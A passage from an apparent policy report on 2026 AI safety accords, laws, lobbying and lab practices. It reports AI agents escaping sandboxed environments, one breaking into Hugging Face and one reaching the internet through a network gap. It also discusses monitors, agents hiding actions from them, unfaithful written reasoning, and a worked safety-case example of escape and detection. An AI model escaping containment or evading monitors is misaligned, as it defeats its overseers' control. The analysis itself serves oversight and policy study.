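| "independent" | Hire a consultancy that hopes for more of its business and that it can dismiss at any time | The auditor has no other business with the company, serves a fixed term, and only the board committee can dismiss it |
| "assessments" | Allow one short review a year, using records that Larkfield selects | The auditor reviews the controls before each major release and can see all logs, question staff and test unreleased models |
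| "operating as intended" | Show that staff follow Larkfield's own procedures | The controls catch at least 95% of simulated break-ins that the auditor plants, within an hour |
| No words on the results | Keep the report private and release the model anyway | The auditor publishes its conclusions, and the release waits until the company has fixed any serious fault |

The third row would change the most. If the auditor planted 200 simulated break-ins among Larkfield's tasks, the program would examine about two of them. Larkfield would fail by a wide margin, and to pass it would have to monitor nearly everything its agents do and respond much faster. That would be expensive and would probably slow some of its research.

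One reason to leave some details out of a one-page agreement is that, as Mondaq argues, rules prescribing each technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. This is a good argument against telling Larkfield which monitoring program to use, but a weaker one against setting the share of break-ins that any program must catch, since a company could meet that target with whatever technology is best at the time. The signatories could still agree on such targets at their regular meetings.

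Mondaq also defends the clause as it stands. Banks and public companies already rely on outside audits, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. Even a narrow audit creates a record, and directors who received a written warning will find it harder to claim later that they did not know. But a company can satisfy this clause so easily that signing it is weak evidence that it is committed to safety.

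### The timetable of December 3

The accord had no dates. Just over nine weeks after the signing, the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. According to CNA (2026) and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company will do three things by December 31, 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
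- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timeline for its technical safety controls

Each company promises to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. It also "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by that date to review its compliance with the accord. The other steps are firm promises, but this one only commits a company to try, so missing the date would not necessarily break it.

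The dates make the accord easier to check. On January 1 a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and silence or a vague answer would be informative. Hiring an auditor is also more definite than working with one in an unspecified way.

The companies still have to deliver only modest things by these dates. For the first layer, the controls themselves, they owe only a plan by the end of December. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also awkward, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. These standards are "internal", so each company can apparently write its own. If the board committee meets on time, it may have little to review except the new standards and the auditor's contract.

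When Stan's article appeared on December 6, none of the deadlines had arrived, and the timetable was the main progress on the accord. Before signing the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators, so they might have met the auditor deadline anyway, depending on the terms on which those evaluators work. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had made no such promise on September 12, so the accord will deserve more of the credit if they hire credible auditors.

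### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted discussions on the second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at the Élysée Palace on November 9. Around 50 people took part, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Four research and civil society groups also signed, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, LawZero. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*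 (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and no longer listed Sakana AI.

The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign it either, and neither SpaceXAI nor Nvidia is on either list. Only Anthropic and OpenAI therefore signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Microsoft signed the Paris Call after declining to sign the accord. Several other signatories, such as the video company Synthesia, do not build the most capable general-purpose models.

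#### What the signatories promised

The Paris Call is longer than the accord and covers more. Developers of frontier models promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare models, which the accord does nothing to help with. The text does not settle who decides which findings are sensitive.

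The promise on outside testing leaves companies wide discretion. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that thinks its current arrangements are good enough can keep them.

The most concrete promise is that developers will build fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down a model's operations, including during training and when only their own staff are using it. Covering these stages matters because the summer's break-ins happened during testing. The companies promised to build the mechanisms but did not say what would make them use them, or who could order them to. The promise also covers only operations "within their control", which leaves out copies of open-weight models that other people have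 downloaded, so Mistral, which releases such models, could sign without changing its business.

Elsewhere the developers "acknowledge" or "recognize" points rather than make specific promises. They acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but do not promise any particular defence against it. They say they are committed to early warning, but in the details they only recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

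In a passage that sounds much stricter, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This adds a public promise to a legal duty in countries with demanding standards, but requires nothing of the companies where no authority has set or recognised any.

For their part, the governments agreed to offer confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, and recognised the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. If the governments follow through, these measures could eventually constrain companies more than anything the companies promised.

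#### The missing deadlines

The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc observes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the text, but that such promises will never work without regulators to follow up, "because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

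The record of the Seoul commitments partly supports him, since companies that faced no penalties wrote weak frameworks. But Seoul did set a deadline for publishing the frameworks, so outsiders could name the companies that missed it. Nobody can yet do the same for the Paris Call, because there is no deadline for creating the repository or building the shutdown mechanism.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* raises a separate doubt about how much the declaration can achieve without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Adding deadlines would not solve that problem, but it would be easier than persuading both countries to join. The White House accord had no deadlines at first and gained some about two months later. The British government wants AI to be a priority when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies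 that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and it could propose deadlines then.

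## Which safety duties can be enforced, and do companies support more of them?

While AI companies were signing safety promises that no court can enforce, several governments wrote similar duties into law. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The European Union has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. These laws leave many decisions to the companies. Legislation also provides another way to test what the companies said in 2026, because a company that wants more outside control can support a bill that would impose it.

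### Four laws compared

The three American laws use nearly the same definitions, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

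| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The same framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; register every two years | Similar to New York, plus yearly registration and a yearly independent audit | Document models; for the most capable ones, also evaluate them, reduce risks, secure them and report serious incidents |
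| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |

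The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI's recent revenue of $6.7 billion a quarter works out to $1 million about every 20 minutes. At that level of revenue, the largest European fine would be about $800 million. A state might count several failures as separate violations, and a lawsuit would embarrass a company that markets itself as careful, but the state fines alone would not deter a leading company.

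The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer for refusing. None of the three state laws contains a power to stop a dangerous release. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply with the European rules. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not to proceed with a model that exceeds that level. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

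Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. California and New York each dropped an audit requirement from their own legislation. An earlier version of California's bill would have required independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed the requirement. The version of New York's bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 included an annual audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025) reports that Hochul had already proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the audit and brought the law closer to California's.

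By the summer, audit requirements had become much easier to pass into law. The Daily Herald reports that the Illinois House approved SB 315 unanimously, that only five senators voted against it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The White House accord has none of these conditions. However, the first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028, and the industry's leaders expect dangerous capabilities within months.

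### What the laws leave to the companies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and the safeguards required once it reaches them. The bill sets no minimum for any of these subjects, so each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) explains that the attorney general can fine a company for breaking the rules in its own published framework. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague. A promise to "take appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to withhold any model that scores above 40% on a certain test. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification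 within 30 days, so Anthropic could still have removed its old pledge to pause if the pledge had been in such a framework.

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In his review of Amodei's second essay, Zvi argues that this showed Anthropic would submit one document for the law and a different one "for real". He worries that Meta or xAI, with less goodwill, could do the same with the risk reports that Amodei wants to make compulsory.

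When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said its Responsible Scaling Policy would set out what it considers best practice, even where that differs from or goes beyond the law. This is a fair reason to have two documents, since laws usually set minimum standards. But the rule that a company must follow its legal framework doesn't cover promises that appear only in the voluntary policy, and these may well be the hardest to keep.

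Another gap is in incident reporting. Under SB 53, a company must report harm on the catastrophic scale described above and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. It must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody was reported hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. So OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether that happened, but most people would expect an AI safety law to clearly cover the best-known AI safety incident of the year.

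The definition of a frontier model may also be too narrow. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. As developers learn to do more with the same computing power, a fixed threshold excludes more of the models it was meant to cover. The European threshold is ten times lower and should remain effective for longer.

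### When a broken promise is illegal

Consumer protection law may still cover promises outside these frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that signed the accord, tells customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls but never hires one. The FTC would have a good case, because Larkfield would have misled any business that chose its models partly for that reason.

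The case would be much weaker if Larkfield hired an auditor, dismissed it a year later and announced the change. Larkfield could say that it meant to keep its promise when it made it, and new customers would know that the auditor was gone. A company that openly weakens a safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, therefore runs little risk under this law.

Even if the FTC wins, a first case usually ends with an order to stop the deception, often with years of outside checks but no fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court weakened the remedy further by ruling, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency could not use its main route to court to recover customers' money. Large penalties tend to come only when a company breaks an earlier order, which can take years, and an AI company can release many generations of models in that time. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises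 in 2012 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

SB 53 goes further on this point than federal law. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, whether or not a customer relied on them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. State attorneys general can also ask courts for much more than fines. Eight states suing OpenAI want a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A court may well refuse, but such an order would restrain OpenAI more than any promise it has made.

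### What Washington did without a licensing law

No federal law requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks frontier AI companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. Companies may decline, and they still decide what to build and when to release it. According to the newsletter aicentral (*Free to Build*, 2026), an earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review, and the White House shelved it in May after lobbying by Musk and Zuckerberg.

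Less than two weeks after the order, the government took much stronger action under a different law. On June 12 it used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to halt access to two of its most advanced models. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

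So the government could take a leading company's best products off the market for almost three weeks without any law on AI safety. That is more than California, New York or Illinois can do. But this power depends on what officials want at the time, and companies cannot prepare for an unwritten standard. Zvi supports a power to block models before the case for doing so has been argued, but says its ad hoc use in June damaged relations with allies and confidence in American technology. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

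A company might want such a procedure to protect itself, whatever it thinks about safety. That makes some of the evidence from Anthropic's lobbying harder to interpret. Amodei's call for a legal power to block dangerous models is an exception, because he published it two days before the export controls hit his company.

### Who wants to override the states?

Much of the political fight has been about preemption, in which a federal law removes states' power to make their own rules on the same subject. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) examined how Congress had treated earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food. It found that when Congress overrides state laws, it usually puts a federal rule in their place, and that federal regulation is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than a single national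 one.

In 2025 congressional Republicans made the first big attempt to block state regulation of AI, proposing a ten-year ban that offered the states nothing in return. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the ban, which angered White House officials. Amodei also attacked it in The New York Times as "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate rejected the ban in July 2025. Most technology companies were trying to please the new administration, so Anthropic took a real risk by acting on its stated position.

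A White House outline from March 2026 still contained so little on frontier AI that Zvi, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, called it largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and the RAISE Act without a substitute. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that offered more. It would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In exchange, licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

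In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override fewer state laws. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether the very largest developers' safety frameworks are good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in the newsletter amuseonx. Auditors in Illinois will not have to make that judgement. The federal requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

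Companies often defend preemption as a way to avoid obeying several sets of rules at once. That concern is reasonable, but Illinois's SB 315 already addresses much of it by letting the state accept compliance with a substantially equivalent federal standard in place of its own. A strong federal law would therefore cause little duplication in Illinois, and overriding SB 315 would matter most if the federal law were weaker.

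### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's record on state laws was good until the autumn. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei says the company supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. He argues that publishing safety information is no longer enough, and that frontier models should have to pass tests, as aeroplanes do. The same month, Anthropic wrote that without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate."

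In October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe on the scale defined in SB 53, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

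Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects the first reactions. Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, with better access for auditors than the FRONTIER Act. But it gave the government much less power to write rules or shut down a model in an emergency. Bullock added that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic had particular reason for distrust because it had lost access to its Pentagon business in February and to its own best models in June.

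Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied to the critics that the draft was an early text for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. The company had copied the danger threshold from California's law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider that threshold. He also promised to revise the preemption clause so that states clearly keep an important role, but said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill that put no limits on regulation. He pointed to improvements made since the summer's incidents, which would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model and would require companies to report when a model broke out of containment and reached outside systems.

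That last duty would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 may not. Still, Cimino's explanation doesn't account for the weakness of the rest. People who expect to compromise usually first ask for more than they will accept, but Anthropic began with less than an existing bipartisan bill. Zvi adds that the company was offering preemption to a Republican Congress just before elections that would strengthen supporters of regulation.

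### Amodei's five principles

On November 30 Amodei proposed something far more demanding. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), though hostile to him, gives a detailed summary of his five principles for legislation:

1. Companies must assess a new frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They must disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, must test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government may block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
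3. Every frontier AI company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve later models. There would be narrow exceptions for safety work.
5. A qualified agency sets the safety and security measures that each level of capability requires. It may block a model that lacks them even if the model poses no imminent danger.

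Amodei describes this as an early outline. He wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. The table compares his essay with the draft that his lobbyists circulated a few weeks earlier.

| | Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Amodei's essay (November) |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may block a model | Only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | For any unacceptable risk, or when safeguards fall short of the model's capabilities |
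| Who blocks it | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A government agency, following a defined procedure |
| Outside evaluators | Registered evaluators review the company regularly | Evaluators work inside the company |
| Using AI to improve AI | No waiting period | An initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| State safety laws | Some overridden | States mostly free to go further |

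The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each new model helps to build the next one, a company with a 90-day wait could complete at most about four such rounds a year, or six with a 60-day wait, however fast its AI worked. If a round takes a year, a 90-day wait lengthens it by only a quarter. If AI shortens the work to a week, the same wait cuts the number of rounds from 52 a year to fewer than four.

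Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks this is still too fast. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Four rounds could be very dangerous if each one brought a large improvement. The danger would depend largely on whether the agency used its power to lengthen the wait.

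Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so approval could help companies justify continuing dangerous work. Anthropic's trouble interpreting its tests of biological knowledge supports their argument. But the same uncertainty could lead a cautious agency to refuse approval, and the principles do not settle who must prove what.

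Hot Air makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic is trying to burden its competitors. It notes that the company's sample legislation defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which it puts at 1% of what today's leading models use. Judging by Kaplan's figures, the threshold is more than 10% of what most of this year's Claude models use. The rules would cover few start-ups, because the framework behind the draft also had a financial test. According to Baker Botts, a company would need annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

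Bullock liked the November essay but no longer gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. He pointed out that the company had supported only one federal bill, its own, which would not do what the essay describes. He concluded that Anthropic's lobbying was consistent with wanting to race towards self-improving AI "with as little oversight" as possible. That conclusion is too sweeping, since Anthropic also supported three state safety laws and opposed the ban on state regulation, which did it some political harm. But those laws were fairly mild, and the October draft was the company's clearest chance to ask for strict federal rules.

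Amodei says passing as much of the five principles as possible will be one of his top priorities. As an easy test of whether he means it, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

### What the other companies lobbied for

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In 2026 it supported the Illinois audits. By September its lobbyists were also backing parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner reports that amuseonx cites. This goes a little further than Altman's public support for consistent federal safety requirements and independent auditors, because the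 bill would make outside assessment a legal duty.

OpenAI may also have commercial reasons to support the bill. The newsletter warns that if only a few organisations can get a licence to assess models, companies will have to queue for approval, and rich ones can afford to wait longer. To limit this problem, the bill reserves the strictest assessments for the largest developers and requires a yearly review of the market for assessors. Some members of Congress want more than OpenAI has supported. The Democrat Josh Gottheimer, for example, wants the government itself to review the most advanced models.

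Google also opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it asked for national rules on frontier AI instead of differing state rules. Hassabis has proposed a standards body whose reviews could become mandatory. That is compatible with national rules, so Google's lobbying and its statements do not clearly conflict. But Google's leaders have not publicly backed a specific bill that would make the reviews mandatory.

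Meta opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code, and Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against the longer federal review. Several of Meta's senior researchers signed "Pacing the Frontier", but the company itself had never called for stricter laws, so resisting them did not contradict its position.

Musk's record is mixed. He supported SB 1047 in 2024, when most of the industry opposed it, and xAI accepted the safety chapter of the European code. Yet he reportedly joined Zuckerberg in lobbying against the 90-day review in May 2026, four months before he wrote that Amodei was right about pacing. He may have changed his mind in between, but he has not backed any of the federal bills.

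### Campaign money

Companies and their leaders also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. The best-funded group on the industry's side, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife in 2025. The group wants a single national approach to AI and campaigns against politicians who favour strict state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

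Brockman's donations were personal, so they don't prove what OpenAI wants. But he is the company's second most prominent leader, and he signed the White House accord on its behalf. While OpenAI supported a state audit law in Illinois, Brockman, its president, was funding a campaign against the author of a similar law in New York. Lawmakers could reasonably wonder which showed OpenAI's real position.

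Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. The donation was consistent with the company's public statements, but it was only about a fifth of Leading the Future's initial funding. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Not all of its lobbying was about safety; in California it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour data centres.

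Meta put $65 million into the elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry, then quietly took back $25 million. Zvi sees this as a sign that the balance of power was shifting, and quotes an observation that opponents of regulation were spending far less than they had advertised. Meta may have concluded that its money was no longer winning votes, or that publicly fighting safety rules had become a liability after the summer's incidents. It could have reached either conclusion while still opposing regulation, and it left $40 million in the campaign, twice what Anthropic gave to the other side.

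## What did companies change inside their labs?

Between August and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed how they train, test and protect their models. OpenAI made most of its changes after its agents had escaped from supposedly closed environments, while Anthropic described its main changes as precautions. How a company trains its own models is a more direct test of its worries than what it seeks from lawmakers through lobbying and donations, because it can change its training without anyone's permission.

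### OpenAI's August pause

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff used the time to harden the company's research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while researchers used smaller runs to look for evidence that the models were aligned.

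OpenAI had two reasons to slow down. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on August 7 it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

In response to the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then let each type of work resume after checking it. The extra restrictions on Astra were closer to a precaution, since they rested on preliminary test results. They also followed an existing commitment, because OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already required safeguards during the development of any model with critical capabilities. A company trying to avoid that requirement could have waited for firmer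 results.

Monitoring was the most expensive lasting change. OpenAI had previously monitored mainly its employees' use of frontier models and its biggest training runs, leaving some other work with tools unmonitored. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company that spends $50 million running models would spend another $10 million monitoring them.

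The investigators rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites findings by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere that this reasoning does not always reflect what drives the model's behaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions.

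Two weeks after the announcement of the August pause, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### The September pause

On September 20, with the new safeguards in place, an agent in a training run that should have had no access to the live internet found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports. Work resumed on October 1. OpenAI counts this as an 11-day pause, but some of the work may have stopped for less time because the company halted the affected run first.

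The agent was only looking for help with a search task, and the monitoring caught it. The response was more worrying. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone halted it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. In August, OpenAI had allowed 30 minutes for that decision.

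OpenAI also abandoned the model involved, although its training already penalised this behaviour. That was a bigger sacrifice than a pause because the company discarded training it had paid for.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. It had kept some internet connections for services such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its statement that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

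Since then OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access. It intends to keep the rule until it considers its safeguards adequate, and was still defending the rule in mid-November. Outsiders have little independent evidence about the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

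During the same pause, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 as a precaution, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Customers could see that the model was not on sale.

### How a safety case works

OpenAI explained the September escape by citing its safety case for the run. The case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

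Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as deploying it. With a safety case, the company has to give reasons for going ahead even if nobody has found a specific danger.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, wants to train a coding agent for a month. It claims that the agent will not harm any outside system, and supports the claim with three steps:

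1. The agent cannot reach the internet. Testers tried 300 times to get out and failed every time.
2. If the agent does get out, a monitor will notice. In tests it caught 190 of 200 staged escapes.
3. If the monitor notices, the run will stop before the agent does any damage. In 20 drills, staff stopped it within a minute.

A good reviewer looks for gaps in each step. After 300 failures in a row, the success rate could still be about 1% per attempt, and an agent may try thousands of times. So the reviewer assumes a 10% chance that the agent escapes during the month. The monitor misses 5% of staged escapes, which suggests a 0.5% chance of an unnoticed escape.

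But multiplying the two numbers makes sense only if the safeguards fail independently. If the agent escapes by taking over a server that also runs the monitor, nobody will notice, so the chance of an unnoticed escape could be as high as 10%. The reviewer can demand that Larkfield put the monitor on a separate server, or refuse to let the run start.

OpenAI's September run failed at the equivalent of steps 1 and 3. The agent reached the internet and the monitor detected this, but the run continued for hours. After a mistake like this, a safety case helps a company find which assumption was wrong and which other runs depend on it, though it doesn't prevent the mistake.

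### Who can refuse a training run?

On September 29, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. It recommended that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each case, and that any one of them be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. It also recommended that the managers in charge of a run be held accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

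This gives the people who most want a run to go ahead a personal reason to make it safe, but it may also give them a reason to play down small incidents. The guidelines also recommend that the company store records of what agents did in a form nobody can alter later, which helps with that problem. They advise against letting automated graders see a model's written reasoning, because a model that loses points for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry it out without writing it down.

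OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The September guidelines did not cover how employees or customers use models. By November 18, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board "may" be involved in these decisions, so it is unclear when they must be.

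### A central off switch

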